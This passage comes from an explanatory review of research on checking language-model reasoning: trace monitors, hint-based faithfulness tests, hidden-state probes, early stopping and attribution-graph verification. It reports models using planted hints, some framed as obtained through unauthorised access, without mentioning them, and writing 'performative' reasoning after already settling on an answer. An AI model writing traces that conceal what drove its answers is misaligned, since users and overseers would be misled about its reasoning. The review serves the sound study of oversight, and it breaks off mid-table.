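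The monitors were worse at locating errors than at detecting them. On average, they flagged 62% of the faulty solutions when blind but named the right step in only 26%. Finding the exact step is hard, since the physicists and the debating models agreed on it only 51% of the time when both named one. Monitors that saw the solution one step at a time, as they would while a model is still reasoning, found the right step in only 20% of the faulty solutions.

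### A trace can be needed and still be wrong

Most of the false steps in the 24 solutions with right answers did not affect the answer. The model later corrected them, abandoned that line of reasoning, or made them in side remarks or calculations that the answer did not depend on. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of these two answered a question about whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down". The frequency also falls, so the answer was right by luck.

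*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often right answers come with invalid reasoning traces, using artificial school problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). A correct trace adds 21 glands and 18 ilea to get the organs per manatee. A trace that adds 21 manatees and 18 ilea gets the same total from the wrong quantities, and the program marks it as invalid.

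Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model (124 million parameters) on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid traces, and then tested it on longer problems.

| Operations | Answers that were right | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On problems with 23 operations, just over half of the invalid traces that reached right answers had correct arithmetic and defined every quantity before using it, so a reader could find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem. In most of these cases, either the wrong quantity happened to give the right value or a later multiplication by zero cancelled the mistake.

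A validity check would still have been useful for judging the answers. At 23 operations, 94% of valid traces ended in right answers, against 32% of invalid ones. Scoring valid traces 1 and invalid traces 0 would give an AUROC of 0.81. Some valid traces end in wrong answers because the program checks which quantities a step uses but not whether the step should add or multiply them.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on traces in which they had scrambled the first 30% of the sentences, so it learned to write an unreadable block before its ordinary sentences. It got 75% of the 15-operation problems right, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without any trace. The traces clearly helped, but none of them passed the check. Training on traces from unrelated problems did not help in the same way. A model trained like this got 82% of problems within the training range right,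 compared with 88% for the model without traces.

All these models are tiny by current standards, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying the percentages to leading systems. Invalid traces became more common on longer problems, which is a reason to test monitors on problems as hard as those they will be used for.

### Does the trace show what determined the answer?

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, so they often introduce a known influence on the answer and check whether it appears in the trace.

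Anthropic published an experiment of this kind in April 2025. A model answered a multiple-choice question, then answered it again with a hint in the prompt. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or an answer hidden in made-up data about the question. When the hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For more worrying hints, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful traces were longer on average than faithful ones, so a preference for short traces doesn't explain the omissions. Anthropic also trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems to make it rely more on its written reasoning. Claude mentioned hints more often at first, but the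 rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Newer models differ widely in how often they disclose a hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models with the same six types of hint, and disclosure ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the hint types, disclosure was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that attributed an earlier answer to the model itself. These rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who can't see the trace would miss most of the disclosures.

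In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested 11 models on questions that each model could usually answer, adding hints that pointed to a wrong option. They measured how often a model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 38 points for GPT-5.5. In each undisclosed case, the model gave a wrong answer and an explanation that left out the cause. No leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

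Models can also write unfaithful traces when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered "Yes" to both and gave a coherent argument for each answer, although at least one had to be wrong.

Some researchers think the hint test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can omit one influence and still contain steps that the answer depends on. Its second test makes the model unlearn a reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes. Among the Llama-3.2-3B traces that failed the hint test and were suitable for the second test, at least half contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it.

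### Tasks that require written work

A hint that simply names an option takes no work to use, so a model doesn't need to write about it. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning, and that harder ones might make it more difficult for a model to hide what it did. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, followed up on this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025).

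METR chose mathematics problems that a model had failed in all of ten attempts and added a clue to the answer. If the model then solved the problem, it had presumably used the clue. Some clues required work, such as counting the characters in a line of text and adding 4,002. Among 21,272 traces where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

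This definition is looser than Anthropic's, since a trace that shows the calculation counts as faithful even if it doesn't acknowledge the clue. By the stricter definition, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to get models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored most of them. Still, a monitor that never saw the clue detected its use from the trace and the output in 99.3% of cases, with false alarms in 3.8% of the traces where there was no clue. It did about as well on easy clues, which models often failed to mention.

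Dhoot and colleagues found a similar pattern with hints that require calculation. One hint numbers the options from A = 0 and gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, where X is 23 and D is 3. The result is 2, so the hinted option is C. For most models, undisclosed use of such hints fell close to the rate expected without a hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed them often but nearly always disclosed it. The experiment can't show whether the other models were unable to work out the hint or just less inclined to follow it.

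Whether a task requires written reasoning depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues compared how accurately models worked out a hint with written reasoning and when they had to answer immediately. For hints based on multiplying large numbers, written reasoning raised accuracy by 0.44 to 0.56 for GPT-5.5 but by at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8, which could do most of these calculations without writing anything down. More capable models may therefore need to write down less of their reasoning on the same problem.

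Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, a reader may not be able to use that reasoning to check the answer. The scrambled traces in Puduppully and colleagues' experiments contributed to the model's answers, but no reader could have checked the answers from them.

### Validity, faithfulness and correctness

Readers can ask three separate questions about a trace: whether it is valid, whether it is faithful and whether the answer is right. A trace is valid if each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, regardless of what produced the answer. The table uses the earlier example of 15% of 80, which is 12.

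| Steps in the trace | What determined the answer | Valid? | Faithful? | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 4 = 12 | The steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 + 4 = 12 | A hint in the prompt | Yes | No | Yes |
| 9 + 3 = 12 | The steps | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8 + 5 = 13 | The steps | No | Yes | No |
| 8 + 5 = 13 | A hint in the prompt | No | No | No |

In the third row, the model makes two mistakes that cancel out, taking 10% of 80 as 9 and 5% as 3. No row has a valid trace and a wrong answer, because if the problem's premises are true and every step follows, the conclusion is true, and the answer can be wrong only if it differs from that conclusion. A reader who has checked every step of a calculation therefore knows that the result is right, even if the model took it from a hint.

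Faithfulness matters more when the reader can't check every step, or when the answer can't be strictly derived. For many medical questions, the model weighs evidence, and the reader has to trust that the trace includes what influenced the answer. Anthropic describes a question about what increases cancer risk, with a hidden hint that points to fish, a wrong answer. The model argues at length for fish and never mentions the hint. A reader who knew about the hint would discount the whole argument, but someone who saw only the trace would have no reason to.

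## Can probes on hidden states judge an answer while the model is still reasoning?

A probe uses a model's hidden states rather than its written trace, so it can score the reasoning at any point, even where the text expresses no doubt. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores can separate right answers from wrong ones before a reasoning model has finished.

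### Scoring the answers inside a trace

Reasoning models often reach an answer, check it, try another approach and reach an answer again. A single trace can therefore contain several intermediate answers, which Zhang and colleagues used as training data:

1. A model solves up to 1,000 training problems from one dataset, and a program splits each trace into paragraphs.
2. Words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "double-check" mark the start of a new line of reasoning, and the program joins the paragraphs of each line into a chunk.
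3. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracts the intermediate answer from each chunk and compares it with the reference answer. Chunks without an answer join the nearest chunk that has one.
4. The researchers save the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each chunk and train a small classifier to predict whether the chunk's answer is right.

They did this for QwQ-32B and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each classifier could have a small hidden layer or none. Of the 24 they selected, 15 had none, so a linear probe was usually enough.

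The table shows results for the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the ECE. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2025 | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

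A probe trained on older AIME problems had an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.10 on AIME 2025.

Probes transferred well between the two easier mathematics sets, but the one trained on GSM8K was close to chance on logic. This is partly because answers to the logic questions are hard to judge, since even the probe trained on them reached an AUROC of only 0.67. That probe ranked mathematics answers better than logic answers. Calibration transferred less well than ranking. On AIME, the logic probe had an AUROC of 0.81 but an ECE of 0.31, so its scores ranked the answers usefully but were badly wrong as probabilities. Transfer also varied by model. For QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of only 0.55 on GSM8K.

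When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the probes' expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across the six models, but a probe with a low ECE was not always useful. For QwQ-32B on GSM8K, the ECE was 0.03, yet at a cut-off of 0.5 the probe was hardly more useful than a constant score because it accepted almost every answer. Of the answers it accepted, 83% were right.

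### Prediction before the answer appears

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on hidden states from earlier in each chunk to predict whether the next intermediate answer would be right. On MATH, the probe for the distilled Llama model was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway, 74% just before the end and 79% at its best. Its AUROC also rose through the chunk. But about 77% of the intermediate answers in the training data were right, so if the test data were similar, accepting every answer would have been about as accurate as the best probe.

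In this test, "before the answer" means before the next answer. Each MATH trace contained about six intermediate answers, so for most chunks the model had already written at least one, and the next might repeat it. So the probe may partly be judging an answer already in the text, which is the problem Kirin found in the logic questions.

A signal from the start of a trace avoids this problem, but it may only reflect how hard the question is. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.787 for a probe on the first reasoning step of a small Qwen model, against 0.800 at the end of the trace. A classifier that used only the words of the first step scored 0.197 lower. The paper takes this to mean that the model "knows" from the first step whether its reasoning will succeed. But the hidden state also depends on the question, which the word classifier was not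 given, so the probe could have done better just by detecting hard questions. The test had only 89 cases.

Kirin's experiments suggest that question difficulty explains much, but not all, of the signal in hidden states from early in the reasoning. Once the baseline included difficulty, these hidden states added little when comparing answers to different questions, but they still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

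Waiting until the model has answered improves the estimate. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) trained probes on five open models before and after they answered. The later probes had a lower ECE at most layers, on factual, logic and mathematics questions.

### Stopping when the score is high enough

A probe that scores intermediate answers can save computation. Zhang and colleagues went through finished MATH traces by the distilled Llama model and took the first answer whose score exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 reduced token use by 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% for the full traces to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 reduced token use by 19% and kept accuracy at 88.6%.

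Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, while the probe with a threshold of 0.8 gave 87.4% using a similar number of tokens. The study did not test stopping when the same answer has appeared twice, which would need no access to hidden states.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are right but fail to use this information efficiently. The savings show that the model often kept writing after reaching an answer that a probe could identify as probably right. This doesn't establish that the model itself could have used the signal, because the probe was trained to detect it using thousands of answers already marked right or wrong.

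### Predicting which answer the model will give

A probe can also predict what the model's final answer will be, whether or not that answer is right. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used such probes to find out when a model settles on an answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B on two four-option multiple-choice benchmarks, a corrected version of MMLU and the 198 hardest questions of GPQA. At each point in a trace, they compared three predictions of the model's final choice.

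**Attention probe.** This probe takes a weighted average of all the hidden states so far at one layer:

$$\phi(X) = \sum_i a_i x_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot q}}{\sum_j e^{x_j \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$, and $q$ is a learned vector that determines each token's weight in the average. A linear classifier then turns the average into probabilities for the four options. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, this probe predicted the final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the trace. A linear probe on single tokens reached only 32%, probably because the information is at particular tokens, which a probe that reads just one token will usually miss.

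In forced answering, the researchers cut the reasoning trace off, add the end-of-reasoning marker and the start of an answer, and read the model's probabilities for the four answer letters.

The **text monitor** is Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reads the reasoning trace so far and predicts which option the model will choose, or returns "N/A" if the text doesn't yet favour one.

On MMLU, where most questions mainly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared these patterns by measuring how fast each method's accuracy rose along the trace and averaging the difference between these slopes.

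| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Suppose the monitor's accuracy rises steadily from 10% to 95% over a trace and the probe's from 75% to 95%. The slopes are 0.85 and 0.20, so the difference is 0.65. A difference near zero means the two improve at about the same rate, as they did for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA. Their accuracy can still differ, since the difference in slopes would also be zero if one stayed 20 points above the other throughout.

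Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already strongly committed to an answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. On an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

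The size of the gap on MMLU depends partly on the monitor's instructions, which were not to solve the question and to return "N/A" unless the text clearly leaned towards an option. Its accuracy therefore had to start low, whereas the probe and the forced answer could use whatever the model had recalled while reading the question. Also, text that leaves the answer unchanged may still be a real check that confirmed it.

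The model changed direction in its text less often when it seemed settled on an answer. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces had 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations and backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Whether these changes of direction came before or after a shift in the probe's output varied between models and question sets, so they don't reliably mark when the model changes its answer.

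How early an answer becomes predictable also depends on the model. On MMLU, the probe's average accuracy was 55% for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters and 73% for one with 32 billion. Smaller models seem to need more of the written reasoning to answer the same question.

### A settled answer can be wrong

Zhang and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether the answer was right, whereas Boppana and colleagues trained theirs to predict which letter the model chose. If a model is going to name Sydney as the capital of Australia, a good probe of the second kind will put nearly all its probability on Sydney from the start. That correctly predicts the model's answer, but anyone who read it as a confidence score would wrongly conclude that the answer was almost certainly right.

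One of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces shows the risk of stopping early when a probe is confident. The question asked what a print statement does in Python 3. The probe first predicted option B, which follows Python 2 syntax, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 the reasoning text identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe moved to another answer. A rule that stopped at 90% would have returned option B, which the model later rejected.

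Such cases were rare enough for early stopping to work well on average. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy, but the detailed results for DeepSeek-R1 show savings of 68% on MMLU when stopping at 95% confidence and 50% on GPQA when stopping at 80% confidence. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy, so a model that was right 90% of the time would drop to about 87%.

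*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also stops a trace when a probe indicates that the model has settled on an answer. Stopping there lost less accuracy than cutting every trace at a fixed percentage of its length, including on questions unlike those used to train the probe. The difference was largest on AIME 2025, where traces are long.

### Which wrong answers the probe misses

Even a probe trained on correctness gives similarly low scores to problems the model can't solve and problems it nearly solved. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden states can be used to distinguish these failures, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 35,854 hard mathematics problems.

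To classify a wrong trace, they sampled continuations from many points in it, as Math-Shepherd does, usually eight per point. If $V_t$ is the share of continuations from step $t$ that reach the right answer, the best chance still ahead in the trace is

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

Subhnil and colleagues treat a trace as lost once $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. Suppose the shares of successful continuations at steps 0 to 5 are 0.625, 0, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. The trace isn't lost at step 1, because the share rises to 0.5 at step 2. The fatal step is step 3, after which no continuation succeeds. They call a trace with a fatal step a PIT.

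The main probe reads the hidden states of two layers at each step and predicts whether the final answer will be right. The table shows how many of the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong traces fell into each class and how many the probe missed, meaning that it gave a score of 0.5 or more at the end of the trace.

| Type of failure | Could the model still reach the right answer? | Share of wrong traces | Missed by the probe |
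|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Not from any point tested | 53% | 80% |
| Fatal step (PIT) | At first, but not after that step | 38% | 81% |
| Near miss | Yes, even at the last point tested | 9% | 47% |

For the smaller model, the probe missed 72%, 71% and 49%.

The probe can have these high miss rates despite an AUROC of 0.81 and an ECE of about 0.02 because only about 17% of the traces were wrong. With so few errors, a calibrated probe scores a trace below 0.5 only when there is strong evidence that it is wrong. If the probe gave most wrong traces about 0.7 and most right ones about 0.9, it would rank them well but flag almost none of the errors at a cut-off of 0.5. A higher cut-off would catch more errors but also flag more right answers.

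Much of the probe's AUROC could be achieved without hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier on eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked or went back over its work. Its AUROC was 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The researchers had decided in advance that a probe had to beat this classifier by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, and theirs fell short. Adding the probe's score to the text features still raised the AUROC by about 0.04.

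The probe was most likely to flag near misses, which are the failures that another attempt could most easily fix. However, this pattern depends on how the probe is trained. A second probe, trained on the success rates of the continuations instead of only the final result, reversed the order of near misses and fatal-step traces. For the larger model, the main probe scored a fatal-step trace above a near miss in 76% of comparisons, while the second probe did so in 40%. The probes' training also differed in other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause.

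### Finding the step that went wrong

Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe to locate the fatal step in a finished trace. They compared it with a rule that uses only the trace's length. Fatal steps typically come 70% to 75% of the way through, so the rule always picks the same relative position.

On 2,289 traces by the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the fatal one in 46.9% of cases, and the probe did so in 46.3% on average. None of the ten training runs produced a probe that beat the rule. Averaging the outputs of five probes improved the result by 2.6 percentage points, but only under one of two training settings. For the larger model, a different probe located 42.9% of the fatal steps, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

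Hidden states may still contain the location of the fatal step. The researchers identified fatal steps from only 4 to 16 continuations at every second step, so some of the labels are probably wrong. In about half the traces, an extraction error also caused the hidden state for the final step to be taken from an earlier one. Subhnil and colleagues think the noisy labels did more harm than the extraction error.

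Finding a fatal step during the reasoning is even harder. A mistake is fatal only if the model doesn't later recover from it, and it may be impossible to tell from the text so far whether the model will.

Probes have done better at a different task, judging whether a step is correct in itself. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) use a small transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters as a probe to score each step as the model writes it. In one version, the probe reads the hidden states of every layer at every token, averages its results over the tokens of a step and estimates the probability that the step is correct. For training, they collected about 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the model that wrote the solution labelled each step, with the reference answer in the prompt.

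The table compares the version trained on the model's own labels with other ways of finding wrong steps in Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The statistic is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a method finds most of the wrong steps and few of the steps it flags are correct. Random scores would give an area equal to the share of steps that are wrong, so each column has its own baseline.

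| Method | Mathematics | Planning and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Process reward model with 7 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| ReProbe, hidden states | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Ni and colleagues compared ReProbe with eight process reward models, which read only the text. ReProbe nearly matched the strongest of them on mathematics and did better than it on the other tasks, although ReProbe was trained only on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found weaker transfer. ReProbe uses far more of the hidden states and has a label for every step, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these matters.

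The test labels came from DeepSeek-R1, which agreed with human labels on about 95% of the mathematics steps and 90% of the others. The model may correct a locally wrong step later and still reach the right answer, so these results don't conflict with the failure to find fatal steps.

Using little compute matters because some systems score many possible next steps and continue from the best ones. MBZUAI's *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026) reports that ReProbe ran 2.6 to 25 times faster than process reward models in this setting. Combining ReProbe with a process reward model worked better than using either alone, which suggests that they catch partly different errors.

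### When the trace leaves out an influence

Researchers can also use forecasting to test what a probe adds to the written reasoning, because they can remove a piece of evidence and see what changes. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a model based on Qwen3-8B that reads news articles, predicts an event and states the probability that its prediction is right.

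The main probe ranked right and wrong forecasts about as well as the stated probability did (both had an AUROC of 0.76), but it was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. Probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76, so the reasoning seems to have added little to the ranking.

A larger model of the same family also seemed to have settled most forecasts before reasoning. When Sarfati and colleagues forced it to answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it on 4% of questions and led to the same wrong answer on 72%.

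The entropy of the model's probabilities over possible forced answers showed where reasoning might help. The researchers divided the questions into thirds by this entropy. With reasoning, the model was right on 56% of the questions in the lowest third, 39% in the middle and 13% in the highest. Reasoning added a few points in the middle and highest thirds and almost nothing in the lowest. When the model answered at once if the probabilities were concentrated enough, it used 30% to 47% fewer tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. Low entropy was a good reason to skip the reasoning, but not to trust the forecast, since 44% of the answers in the lowest third were wrong.

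To test whether the trace reflected the evidence, Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time and compared the new forecast and reasoning with the originals. The stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between two runs of the same prompt. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because each probability is an average of only three samples. The measure of reasoning change compares words and characters, so it could miss a small edit that matters.

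The model more often mentioned the articles it used when researchers had planted them. The researchers added one misleading article to each of 489 prompts. The model adopted the false evidence and mentioned it in 81% of cases, and adopted it without mentioning it in only 2.5%.

Across both experiments, a probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases. When removing an article left the reasoning unchanged, the two still moved in the same direction in 78.5% of cases, although the score moved less than in comparable cases where the reasoning changed. A probe can therefore detect an influence that a reader of the trace would miss. But someone with a single forecast has no second version to compare it with, and the probe's score doesn't identify the article that moved it.

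## Can an error be seen in the computation behind a reasoning step?

A probe's score is based on numbers the model has already computed, and doesn't show how the model computed them. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to detect errors from the computation itself in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), maps which internal components influenced which others during one step of written reasoning. A classifier then uses the structure of that map to predict whether the step is correct.

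### Transcoders and attribution graphs

The feed-forward part of each layer, which papers call the MLP, consists of thousands of simple units called neurons. A single neuron is often active for many unrelated concepts, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. A transcoder is a substitute for one MLP. Researchers train it to turn the same input into the same output using many more units, called features, of which only a few can be active at once. Leaving out constant terms, CRV's transcoders compute

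$$f = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x)\big), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

where $x$ is the input to the MLP and $\hat{y}$ is the estimate of its output. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the largest values, here 128 out of 131,072. Many of the resulting features correspond to something a person can name, such as multiplication.

An attribution graph shows how the active features influence each other and the output on one particular text. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the likely next tokens. It also has error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the influence of a source node $s$ on a target node $t$ as

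$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1 to its target. To make these contributions add up exactly, the method freezes the attention patterns at the values they have on that text.

In one example, a model had to finish the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and wrote "DAG". The graph of its computation had three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading through features that promote the word's first letter. Full graphs can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them, typically removing 90% of the nodes and losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.

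### How CRV judges a step

1. The researchers train a transcoder for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and put the transcoders in place of the MLPs.
2. At the last token of a reasoning step, a program traces influence backwards from the most probable next tokens and builds an attribution graph.
3. The program keeps the parts that account for about 80% of the influence on the output and summarises them as a fixed list of numbers. The list includes how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they are connected.
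4. A classifier learns from these summaries to tell right steps from wrong ones.

The summary also includes two output-level measures, the probability of the top next token and the entropy. Removing the whole group of statistics that contains them lowered the AUROC on arithmetic only from 0.92 to 0.90, so most of the signal comes from elsewhere in the graph.

Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on arithmetic expressions, on Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", and on GSM8K. A larger Llama model labelled each step. For the two artificial sets, they kept a step only if its label matched the result of a program that evaluated the expressions. They also dropped everything after the first wrong step, because it is unclear whether a sound calculation that uses a wrong number should count as right.

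| | Arithmetic | Boolean | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, CRV | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| AUROC, best baseline | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| AUROC, better of two probes | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Steps that were wrong | 1.2% | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| Right steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of errors | 37% | 79% | 80% |

The best baseline on Boolean expressions was the probability of the top token. On the other two sets it was energy, a score computed from the model's raw values for all possible next tokens before the softmax.

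### What a user would see

Even with an AUROC of 0.92, CRV would flag mostly correct steps, because wrong steps are rare. Of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. If CRV were set to catch 95% of the errors, it would flag 114 wrong steps and about 3,660 of the 9,880 correct ones, so only 3% of the flagged steps would contain an error. On Boolean expressions, it would flag more than 400 correct steps for every error it caught.

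CRV is more useful for the steps it doesn't flag. Six of about 6,220 unflagged arithmetic steps would be wrong, or about one in a thousand, compared with one in 83 before the check. A user could also choose a stricter cut-off, which would flag fewer steps but miss more errors. On arithmetic, the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all cut-offs, was 0.29 for CRV, 0.06 for energy and about 0.01 for random scores.

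Some of CRV's performance may come from telling easy steps from hard ones. On GSM8K, introductory phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step" count as correct steps, and a classifier can score well on those without checking any reasoning. Wording alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the two GSM8K probes that read only the average of a step's token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer) had an AUROC of just 0.56. But those probes may have learned poorly from the few errors available, and no baseline directly tests other simple clues, such as a step's position in the solution. When Zhao and colleagues built the graph before the model wrote the step, the AUROC on arithmetic was still 0.86. This may mean that the error was already developing, or just that the next step was difficult.

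### Errors look different on different tasks

The next table shows the AUROC when the classifier learns from one set of problems and judges another.

| Trained on | Arithmetic | Boolean | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Boolean | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on GSM8K than energy, even though GSM8K problems are largely arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors on different tasks leave different patterns in the graph. One classifier can learn several patterns if it is trained on all the tasks, but a user couldn't rely on it for a new kind of question.

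Attribution graphs also helped predict errors when a model answered questions from retrieved documents. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* that graphs for right answers had longer paths and spread influence over more tokens, while graphs for wrong answers were more fragmented and depended on a few dominant tokens. Their classifier was on average 11.5% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was correct. They did not compare it with a probe. The right and wrong answers were also to different questions, so the differences between the graphs may partly reflect how hard the questions were.

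### Two errors corrected by hand

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to change the model's behaviour. Given (7\*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly found 5 + 9 = 14 but then calculated 7 \* 14 = 98 instead of adding 7 first. CRV flagged that step, and the graph contained an unusually active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 7 and reached the right answer, 147.

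The other case needed the opposite change. For (-(5+(4\*9))), the model treated the leading minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and answered −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature led it to multiply 41 by −1 and give the correct answer, −41.

These corrections are evidence that the features affect the errors rather than merely accompany them. But they are only two cases, and the paper doesn't report how many attempts failed or whether changing other features would have worked too. A person also had to interpret the features and decide which way to change them. The classifier uses only summary statistics, so it can flag a step but doesn't identify what went wrong.

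### Why did the probes do so badly?

The probes in Zhao and colleagues' tests were barely better than chance, although probes have done well on reasoning models and on arithmetic. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign of sums such as 327 + 471. One probe predicted the digit the model was about to write and another predicted the correct digit, so a difference between their predictions signalled an error.

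*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) provides an even closer comparison, using the base version of the model that Zhao and colleagues tested.

| | Model | What the probe judged | Hidden state | Share wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
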